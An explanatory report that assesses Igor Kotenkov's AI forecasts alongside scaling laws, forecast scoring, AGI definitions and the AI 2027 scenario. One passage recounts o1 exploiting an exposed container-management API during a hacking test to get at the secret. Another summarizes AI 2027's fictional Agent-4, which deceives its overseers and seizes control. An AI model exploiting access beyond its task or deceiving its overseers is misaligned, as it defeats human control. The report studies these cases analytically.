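# Igor Kotenkov's AGI forecasts and bets on scaling

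## Who Igor Kotenkov is and how a dated forecast is judged

Igor Kotenkov (Игорь Котенков) writes about artificial intelligence in Russian. He runs the Telegram channel "Сиолошная" (Sioloshnaya, @seeallochnaya) and publishes articles and talks on Habr, a Russian-language site for programmers, and on YouTube. Anyone who comments on AI for long faces the questions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and whether more computing power will keep producing more capable models. AGI means an AI able to do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Readers can later check a commentator's answers only if those answers were specific enough to be proved wrong.

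This report can judge Kotenkov's answers from only two pieces of writing, both from autumn 2024. It leaves out his channel posts, talks, career and audience size because it has no source for them.

### A benchmark and an article

*LLM Bulls and Cows Benchmark* (stalkermustang, 2024) is a small program on the code-sharing site GitHub that makes language models play a number-guessing game. In it, stalkermustang links to @seeallochnaya as "my Telegram channel". A subscriber to the channel had claimed to have tried various models on the game, found that none could solve it, and concluded that language models cannot reason. When asked for the chats, the subscriber said they were gone, but later mentioned that o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, had solved the game in about 20 moves. So stalkermustang spent three evenings, while also playing a video game, getting an AI coding agent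 to build a proper test.

In the game, one player writes down a four-digit number with no repeated digits. The other guesses, and learns after each guess how many digits are in the right place and how many belong to the number but sit elsewhere. A perfect player needs at most seven guesses; stalkermustang allowed the models 15. OpenAI's o1-mini won 60% of its 25 games, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36% of 50, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 30% of 50. Claude 3.5 Haiku won none. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 41% to 77% for o1-mini and 24% to 50% for Sonnet, and stalkermustang warns readers about them. On 23% of its turns, o1-mini put its guess in bold type against instructions. Each of these counted as a wasted turn, so its score partly reflects how well it followed the required format.

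These results refute the claim that no model can solve the game. Whether winning requires reasoning is a separate question, and stalkermustang mostly assumes that it does rather than arguing for it. Still, the benchmark makes a loose remark testable by setting a rule, a number of trials and a margin of error. A forecast needs similarly precise terms.

The other text is prog.world's *Why OpenAI's New GPT Isn't Hype*, an English article about o1 that reads like a machine translation. Its author invites readers to "my TG channel Sioloshnaya". Kotenkov's name appears in neither text, so the attribution to him depends entirely on the channel.

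Much of the article's closing part deals with safety, and it shows how Kotenkov explains things to lay readers. OpenAI had tested o1 on hacking exercises in which the player must extract a secret string from a program running in a container, a walled-off virtual computer. In one exercise, the target container failed to start. o1 scanned the network for the cause and found the software that manages all the containers, which someone had left exposed by mistake. It used that software to find the broken container, but could not diagnose the fault. It then started a new copy of the container with an altered command that printed the file containing the secret.

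Kotenkov connects this to instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as gaining access and resources. He points out that nobody asked o1 to do this and that nothing strictly forbade it. In his judgment, language models in 2024 were not yet sophisticated enough to plot against people, although people did not fully control the models' behavior. He does not say in what year models might become sophisticated enough.

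The record would have weaknesses even if it were longer. prog.world gives no date for the article, but its contents show that it was written after the preview of o1 came out and before the US presidential election, so between mid-September and early November 2024. The translation is a worse problem. It says that a model learns to "filter the bazaar", which is a word-for-word rendering of Russian slang for watching one's tongue. Near the end, the article describes what will follow once models help to train their successors, and the translation reads "then the end for humans let's finally start living!" A literal reader could take this as a prediction of human extinction. More likely, the first half was a joke that the original showed struck through, and the formatting was lost. Hedges can be lost just as easily, and the meaning of a forecast often depends on them.

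The owner of a Telegram channel can edit or delete a post long after publishing it, so a post read today may differ from the one subscribers saw. The exact wording of a remark made in a talk can't be checked unless someone transcribes it. People also repeat striking claims, whether right or badly wrong, far more often than dull ones, so any collection gathered from memory is a biased sample. An argument is hard to judge when its evidence is missing, as with the subscriber's deleted chats, and the same standard has to apply to the channel's owner.

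### Date, probability, criterion

A forecast is checkable when it gives a deadline for the event, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is the observable condition used to decide whether the event happened. Two remarks in the prog.world article show how much goes wrong when one of these is missing.

Kotenkov writes that the full version of o1 would "perhaps" come out after the US presidential election, or after further rounds of safety checks. OpenAI released it in December 2024, a month after the vote, so he was right in a weak sense. But "perhaps" could mean 30% or 80%, and "after the election" sets no deadline, so a release in 2026 would also have fitted.

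He also passes on a rumor that GPT-5, leaked under the code name Orion, would arrive by the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI released the model it had called Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and released a model named GPT-5 in August. The rumor has a date but no clear criterion, since it was true if we go by the code name but false if we go by the product name. He calls it a rumor, so it should count neither for nor against him.

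### Defining AGI

The term "AGI" will cause more trouble than two names for one product. One person uses it to mean a system that can do any office job, another to mean a system that makes new scientific discoveries, and the two may arrive years apart. A forecaster who never defines the term can later claim to have meant whichever definition fits what happened.

In January 2023, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety met to update their estimates at the request of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. They agreed that AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test (Samotsvety, 2023). In this test, human judges question both the AI and some human participants, called confederates. The test is adversarial because the judges seriously try to identify the machine and the confederates seriously try to show that they are human. The machine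 has to match a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and who may consult experts. It passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the confederates. With ten judges and nine confederates, for example, at least five judges would each have to rate the machine as more human than three or more confederates.

This is about as precise as definitions of AGI get, but it still leaves room for dispute. A system only has to be capable of passing, so AGI could arrive without anyone ever running the test. The date that counts is when the system is developed, which may be well before the public hears of it. Samotsvety concedes a larger flaw, which is that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously capable and valuable. For example, an AI could do every desk job in a company and still be identified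 because it knows too much. The group therefore told its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit". That is sensible advice for people making estimates, but it leaves part of the decision to whoever judges the result.

Even the phrase "by 2030" needs to be defined, since it can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Forecasters also need to state any conditions their forecasts depend on. Samotsvety notes that its figure for 2030 depends significantly on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan. If that happened and AGI came late, some forecasters would want to void the question, but they would need to have said so beforehand.

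### Median and mode

Forecasters often give a year instead of a probability. That year can be the median, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, or the mode, the most likely year. For AGI the two can differ widely, because most forecasters assign some probability to very late dates.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can differ from their median year, as it probably does for F7, one of the eight forecasters whose numbers Samotsvety published. F7 gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026, 33% by 2030, 50% by 2037, 65% by 2050 and 90% by 2250. The probability grows by nearly 6 points a year between 2026 and 2030, about 2.4 points a year from then to 2037, and about 1 point a year from then to 2050. F7's most likely single year is therefore probably before 2030, although the median is 2037. It would be defensible to quote F7 as expecting AGI either "around 2028" or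 "around 2037", but only 2037 is the year by which F7 gave AGI an even chance.

Averaging across forecasters can also mislead. The eight medians run from 2034 to 2060, and two late forecasters pull the mean up to 2041, though half the group had a median of 2037 or earlier. Two members gave no year by which AGI was 90% likely, because they put the chance that it ever arrives at only 80% to 90%, given that a catastrophe might come first.

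### Scoring with the Brier score

Once a forecast has resolved, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many forecasts one takes the average, and lower is better. With invented numbers: a forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not happen the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time.

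Honest forecasters get better scores in the long run. If certain events happen 70% of the time (again an invented number), a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. On any single event, though, the exaggerator has a 70% chance of looking better, with a score of 0.01 against the honest forecaster's 0.09. It takes about 84 independent forecasts for the expected gap of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error, which is roughly when one could start to trust it.

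One outcome is therefore weak evidence about calibration, which is a property of a whole set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true, and likewise at other levels. Stalkermustang used the Wilson interval for the guessing game, where o1-mini's 15 wins in 25 games gave a range of 41% to 77% for its true success rate. The same method gives a range of 21% to 100% after one success in one attempt.

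AGI forecasts are especially hard to judge because AGI arrives once or not at all. If someone publishes probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2035, all three concern the same event and will tend to look good or bad together. Samotsvety acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. Skill at those questions may carry over to one that spans decades, but the record cannot show that it does.

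The forecast "50% by 2030", read as the end of that year, can be graded in December 2026 only if AGI has already arrived, in which case it resolves as a yes. Otherwise it stays open for four more years. Scoring such forecasts early therefore counts the successes but not the failures, which favors whoever gave the highest probabilities. Waiting until 2031 helps only a little, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives, so it is informative only alongside other probabilities from the same person.

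The early forecasts provide a little evidence. Three of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave a 10% chance that a system would meet their definition of AGI by 2025. If no system did, each of them scores 0.01 on that forecast. That is an excellent score, but a person who said 1% would score 0.0001, and the difference is too small to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

Before the deadline, one can reasonably ask whether a forecaster has updated. Suppose someone at the start of 2023 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the eight years. Four years without AGI would rule out half of that probability, or 25 percentage points. The remaining 25 points would then be out of 75 rather than 100, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would fall to a third unless other evidence raised it. A forecaster still at 50% should be able to name that evidence.

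Such revisions also make it unclear which number to grade. Samotsvety's previous published estimate gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. In January 2023, the average of the years by which its members gave AGI a 50% chance was 2041. The group attributes the change partly to spending more time thinking about the question and using current AI systems. The revision may well have been good forecasting, but a fair score includes every version with its date, because grading only the latest ignores the earlier one.

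## Kotenkov on scaling, and what scaling has delivered

The prog.world article on o1 is the only source for Kotenkov's views on scaling. It contains no figures for model size, computing power or spending, and he makes no bets on his predictions. He does give a short argument about how the next models would improve, and most of it can be compared with later events.

Kotenkov starts from a pattern he sees in the field. Researchers devise a "complex" task and show that current models fail at it, and a new generation of models solves it three to five months later. His example is a paper mentioned in the opening remarks at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. prog.world shows one of the paper's problems, which o1 solved "almost always".

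He writes that a new GPT version number usually means a bigger model, a longer training run and better results, though the gain from GPT-5 could be larger or smaller than usual. Such a "colossus" might run short of training data, but he says o1, "or maybe even o2", should generate a significant portion of that data. Smarter models would then help to make smarter models, in what he calls a flywheel.

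People who talk about "scaling" often merge three claims. The first is that companies will keep using more computing power, or compute. The second is that pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, will keep improving models. The third is that companies will earn back what they spend. Kotenkov assumes the first claim, is unsure of the second, and does not discuss the third.

### What the scaling formula predicts

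*Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3, gives an early version of the bet. It describes the "blessings of scale": problems that afflict simple neural networks vanish as the networks grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put numbers on this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

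L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

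Only the part of the loss above E is reducible. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the compute pays for any combination in which that product grows tenfold. The best split makes the model about 2.8 times larger and the training text about 3.5 times longer. Both reducible terms then shrink by the same factor:

10^(−αβ/(α+β)) = 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70

So ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 30%. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. The exponents they estimated, about 0.35 and 0.37, imply a cut of about 34%.

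The formula also supports Kotenkov's worry about a data shortage, though the effect would be gradual. At the best split, with the original exponents, the data term makes up about 55% of the reducible error. With no new text, a larger model can shrink only the other 45%, however much compute is used. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible error by about 25% instead of 30%, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by 36% instead of 51%.

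### From lower error to new abilities

A 30% cut in the reducible loss lowers the total only slightly, because most of the loss is irreducible. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.94, and the cut would bring that down to about 1.86. We can't use the formula to work out what new abilities a model would gain from that drop.

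Long tasks show why. Solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks. Suppose each move has the same chance of being right and a single mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets 99% of moves right will finish about once in 29,000 attempts. At 99.9% it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 90% of the time. Steady improvement in the small steps can look like no progress and then like a sudden leap. On a task the model already does well, the same improvement is barely visible.

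This helps to explain Kotenkov's pattern of models mastering tasks within months, but he overstates how regular it is. His example is a task that models did master, and those are the ones people remember. François Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019 as a test of reasoning, and language models did poorly on them for five years, until OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024. Kotenkov was right about the direction of progress, but his "3-5 months" was too neat.

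A deeper objection is that the formula is only a fit to past experiments. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the field, argued in 2022 that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", as quoted in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. He is right as a matter of logic, but we can't infer from this when the trend will break. Loss can also keep falling on trend while the reductions bring less practical benefit.

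### GPT-4.5 and the pretraining slowdown

Reports that this was happening appeared within weeks of Kotenkov's article. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Kahn (2025) judged in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model's capabilities already lagged those of competitors. OpenAI's own figures show why the reception was muted. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, scored 9%, but o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, scored 87%. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and OpenAI stopped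 offering it to developers within five months.

Defenders and skeptics of scaling disagree about whether pretraining stopped producing worthwhile gains. Defenders point out that GPT-4o had benefited from almost two years of improvements made after pretraining, so GPT-4.5 should be compared with the original GPT-4, which it beat easily. Skeptics reasonably reply that if GPT-4.5 received the same improvements, then roughly ten times the pretraining compute added little. If it did not, OpenAI chose not to put much effort into the most expensive model it had ever made, which suggests that the company was not impressed with it either.

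A third explanation is hardware, since a model can be worth training and still cost too much to run. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* considers a case in which OpenAI and its rival xAI both have models of about 6 trillion parameters ready in January 2026. Nesov estimates that xAI would have enough of Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems, which link 72 chips closely together, to offer its model to all its users at a reasonable speed and price. OpenAI would have to ration its model or charge more. If that is right, part of the problem with GPT-4.5 was that it came out before the machines meant to run it were ready, and pretraining could become worthwhile again as the machines improve.

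Kotenkov said the next gain might be better or worse than usual, so no result could have proved him wrong. But he did identify the data problem before the November reports, and he expected the remedy to come from the o1 line of models.

### Reasoning models and the flywheel

That was his best forecast. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. o1 learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its results improved with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

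The AIME results show the second effect. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000. The three o1 scores come from the same model with different amounts of compute spent on each problem.

Kotenkov expected competitors to catch up with o1, and then open models. Both did so quickly, though not quite in that order. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched o1 on AIME. Anthropic released its first reasoning model a month later. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, models at the start of 2025 reasoned step by step only if a user prompted them to, but by the time of that article most new models did so by default.

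R1 also provided a public test of part of the flywheel. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that its software or another model had checked, and trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on AIME. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size, the model scored 47%.

This shows that a strong model can teach a weaker one, but the flywheel requires the student to surpass the teacher. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) also found that models get worse when they are repeatedly trained on the raw output of earlier models. The way to avoid this is to check the output. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts and a program can identify the correct solution, the next model can train on that one success. This works well in mathematics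 and programming, where solutions are easy to check. It's much less clear how to do it for a business plan or an essay.

At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used earlier models such as o3 to create training material for it. That is close to what Kotenkov predicted (OpenAI skipped the name o2), but OpenAI has not disclosed whether this material was the "significant portion" he expected. He may also have been passing on news, since The Information had already reported in August 2024 that OpenAI was using the model that became o1 to generate data for Orion.

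The strongest case against relying on reasoning models is their running cost. A larger pretrained model is better at every answer, whereas a model that improves by thinking longer incurs the extra cost every time someone uses it. If most of the progress since 2024 came from longer thinking, keeping that progress means continuing to pay for it. The natural reply is that the flywheel lowers this cost, since an answer that took an hour of computing can become training data for a model that then gives it immediately. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this saves, because companies change the base model, the later training and the thinking time together.

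### GPT-5 and the growth of compute

GPT-5 broke the pattern in which a new GPT version number meant a longer training run. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning with a smaller model, where the returns were quicker. OpenAI also merged its two lines of models. Kotenkov had relayed the company's statement that o1 was a separate family for different tasks, but 11 months after o1's debut, GPT-5 handled both kinds of task.

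GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, so it can't show that more compute has stopped helping. Many people still judged scaling by it. TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025) describes a divided response and a sense that progress, "while tangible, may no longer be exponential." The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* asks in its headline whether AI had "just plateaued". *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* points out that people were judging GPT-5 as if it were a big increase in compute. The much stronger models of 2026 ended talk of a general plateau, but they do not settle how much of the gain came from pretraining.

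*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post, argued that compute could stop growing for lack of electricity. At about a kilowatt per chip, the 15,000 to 25,000 chips that trained GPT-4 drew 15 to 25 megawatts. Ten times as many chips as GPT-5 needed would draw 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, and no data center of that size existed. According to a later note at the top of the post, the conclusion is likely wrong because companies can split a training run between sites.

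They are also building much larger sites. OpenAI has agreed to secure about 8 gigawatts for computing equipment at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, more than 300 times the post's estimate for GPT-4. Construction will last until 2032, and OpenAI doesn't have to use all of that power for training, so the agreement is better evidence of its intentions than of any particular training run. Still, Kotenkov's assumption that compute would keep growing looks right for the industry as a whole, though it was wrong for the one model he applied it to.

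### Whether the spending pays

Financial forecasts are the weakest part of the case for scaling. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites reports that OpenAI does not expect a profit until 2029, on revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion that year. Anthropic was expecting revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027. The commenter finds these figures oddly modest for companies supposedly on the verge of AGI, given that Microsoft takes in about $250 billion a year.

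Falling prices make it harder for AI companies to earn back what they spend on models. The price of a given level of AI performance has dropped steeply from year to year, which benefits customers and will probably lead them to use far more AI. But a company that has just paid to develop a leading model has only a short time to charge a high price for it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best defense of the spending in an August 2025 interview, using made-up figures. A company trains a model for $100 million and earns $200 million from it the next year. That same year, it spends $1 billion on a second model. The year after, the second model earns $2 billion and the company spends $10 billion on a third. The company's accounts show a loss of $800 million and then one of $8 billion, although each of the first two models earned twice its cost.

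The argument is valid, but it depends on the next model earning back its cost. In Amodei's example, the first two models together make a $1.1 billion profit. If the third earns back only half of its $10 billion cost, the company loses $5 billion on it, more than four times that profit.

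## Kotenkov's AGI dates and his commentary on AI 2027

Kotenkov doesn't give a year for AGI in his o1 article or his benchmark notes. Both came out before AI 2027, the best-known AGI scenario with specific dates, so neither contains his opinion of it.

The only later evidence of his views is a second-hand summary of a post on his Telegram channel. It appeared in *Collected 13 (out of 53) items for you*, a February 2026 English-language digest of Russian Telegram channels. According to the summary, the length of the tasks that AI can complete had grown from 2 hours to 4, then 8, then 16. The summary describes this growth as exponential so far, but adds that readers should look at the caveats from METR, the research group that measures it, before projecting it to the end of the year.

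Software probably wrote this digest, because an error message about a file it wasn't allowed to open appears in the middle of the text. The digest covers the same post three times in different words. In one version models "now solve" 16-hour tasks, and in another they "now reliably solve" them. A third adds that if the trend holds, "the end-of-year number gets uncomfortable". This last remark is the closest thing to a forecast in the digest, but only the original Russian post could show whether Kotenkov wrote it or the software added it.

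The digest also summarizes a post about leaked OpenAI figures, including the company's own projections of $30 billion in revenue in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027.

### What a 16-hour task means

METR's "time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long skilled people took or on METR's own estimates. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of all 16-hour tasks, so it is wrong to say it completes them "reliably". The tasks are mostly software problems with a clear goal and an automatic score, both of which much office work lacks.

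The measurement is also imprecise at this length, because METR has few tasks that take a person more than a day. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about four doublings above the bottom.

A rough projection supports Kotenkov's caution. Starting from 16 hours in February, doubling every seven months, METR's long-run average, gives about 43 hours by December. Doubling every four months, which is closer to the recent pace, gives about 90. But at that faster pace, a starting point of 6 hours gives only 34 hours, and a starting point of 98 hours gives about 550. Uncertainty about the February starting point therefore affects the projection more than uncertainty about the rate of improvement.

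In December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is consistent with continued exponential growth, but also with much slower growth this year, since 16 hours is already two working days. Kotenkov's remark is too vague to score as a forecast. It has no end-of-year number or probability, and it doesn't mention AGI.

### What happens in AI 2027

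Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander presents Kokotajlo's record as a reason to take the scenario seriously. Kokotajlo wrote a similar piece in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Alexander says a reader could mistake for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". That piece is real evidence of skill, though Alexander is praising a co-author. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where his colleagues include Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting program run by the research organization RAND.

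The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2025 AI agents can order food or fill in a spreadsheet, but they make too many mistakes for most people to rely on them. Specialized programming agents do better. OpenBrain builds enormous data centers and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress (the discovery of better training methods) 50% faster than it would be with people alone. Later that year AI begins to take some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work.

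In 2027, Agent-2, which never stops training, triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and China steals a copy in February. Agent-3 arrives in March and programs better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This makes research only four times faster, because programming is just one part of research and experiments still need computing power. By September, Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

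Agent-4 has also acquired goals of its own. OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that it is deceiving them, a whistleblower leaks this to the press, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of China, and Agent-4 designs a superintelligent successor loyal to itself. The successor wins people's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group controls the superintelligence.

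The mechanism resembles the flywheel in Kotenkov's o1 article, in which smarter models help make even smarter ones. His version is much more modest, since the models mainly supply training data, while in AI 2027 they take over the researchers' jobs. Someone could accept the first idea and reject the second, so we can't tell from his flywheel whether he would find the scenario plausible.

### A later date and a slower pace

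The authors say that 2027 was their modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication. Around the turn of 2026 they released a new forecasting model and moved their dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034.

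Comparing 2027 with 2034 makes the change look bigger than it was, because 2027 was a mode, the single most likely year. "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published," Kokotajlo wrote, adding that they were now "a bit longer still". The AI Futures Project published a post on January 27 correcting misunderstandings about the revision. The revision was still substantial, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all of the programming.

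Two weeks later, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, spans 2027. At publication, the start of that year was 21 months away and the end 33 months away. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives the same range.

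Combining the categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors consider this a worse guide. At 58%, superintelligence would arrive around the start of 2030, and at 84%, around mid-2028.

Both ends of that range are still well before 2034. Part of the gap is because the authors expect computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, which a constant 65% leaves out. A larger uncertainty is that the predictions for 2025 covered a period in which, even in the story, AI was not yet doing much AI research. Grading them tests how well AI 2027 extended existing trends, but it can't test the claim that makes the scenario alarming, which is that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does the research.

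The first evidence on that claim went against AI 2027. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The AI Futures Project has since conceded, in reply to a reader, that its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 was too high. It now estimates that AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The reader suspected that the project was now underestimating the speedup, and pointed out that individual reports of the speedup from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. That range is too wide to say with much confidence how close the acceleration is.

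Altman's target for OpenAI is closer to the original story. In October 2025 he described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an "internal goal", according to the Irish Examiner, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." That deadline is about six months after Agent-4 appears in the story. A company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since ambitious goals help attract staff and investors.

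### Fiction and forecasting

Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction. In form it is one, with an invented company and officials. His objection has merit because a detailed story can be very unlikely and still persuade readers, who tend to judge it by how natural each step feels. If a plot needs 20 independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the whole plot has a 12% chance.

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess, written in detail so that people can think about the consequences and argue with it, and invites others to write rival scenarios. Its writers do not expect events to follow the plot, but they say they put a lot of effort into "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and the 2025 grading supports this. Marcus's label therefore fits the committee vote and the theft of Agent-2 better than the benchmark and revenue figures. The conclusion that superintelligence is near also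 does not depend on every step of the plot, since superintelligence could arrive without a Chinese theft or a whistleblower.

A stronger criticism concerns the mathematics. The authors' original forecast for automated programming relied partly on METR's time horizons, the same trend that Kotenkov warned readers about. In one version of their model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then all the later doublings together take a limited time:

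T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. In June 2025 the blogger titotal pointed out that this happens almost regardless of how capable the models are at the start. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, which a few years of data can't confirm.

AI 2027 defends this assumption by arguing that extending the length of tasks an AI can do may get easier as the tasks get longer. Going from one-hour to one-day tasks requires planning and the ability to recover from mistakes. For an AI that has learned both, going from one-month to one-year tasks may be a much smaller step. This is plausible and would justify some acceleration, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 10%, 3% or zero, and the date depends heavily on that figure.

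Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, raised a different objection in the Irish Examiner, that dramatic timelines leave out many of the complexities of putting AI to use. An army that acquires a superintelligent system still has to fit it into plans and procedures built up over decades. This criticism applies mostly to the later part of the story, where AI transforms the economy and the military within months. It applies less to AI research, which the companies can automate on their own computers without anyone else having to change.

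Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of numerical forecasts for 2025, which offers a fairer comparison than a single scenario. The AI Digest ran the survey and designed it partly to track whether the world was moving toward something like AI 2027. The 2026 edition asked about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Answers to questions like these can be scored within a year, so they are far more useful than an AGI date for judging a commentator.

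### Whether AGI has arrived by December 2026

Almost all of the revisions and grading above predate the results of 2026, including rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". These scores came eight months after the launch, whereas Kotenkov's 2024 rule of thumb was that new models solve a "complex" task three to five months after researchers pose it. The rule had underestimated the time needed for the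 original ARC puzzles by much more.

Mathematics moved even faster. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

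AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In AI 2027, AI does all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027, and the company keeps its human engineers to manage teams of Agent-3 copies.

Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. On November 25 he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026). The estimate implies he doesn't think it has arrived yet. His standard depends on a system's weakest abilities, so an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but kept failing at some ordinary task that most people manage would not qualify.

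Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, would require AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. He has proposed training an AI only on what was known in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In one important respect, this is harder than proving a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have already stated the hypothesis precisely, whereas Einstein had to work out what the problem was. The test might also be impractical, because there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a strong model. "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

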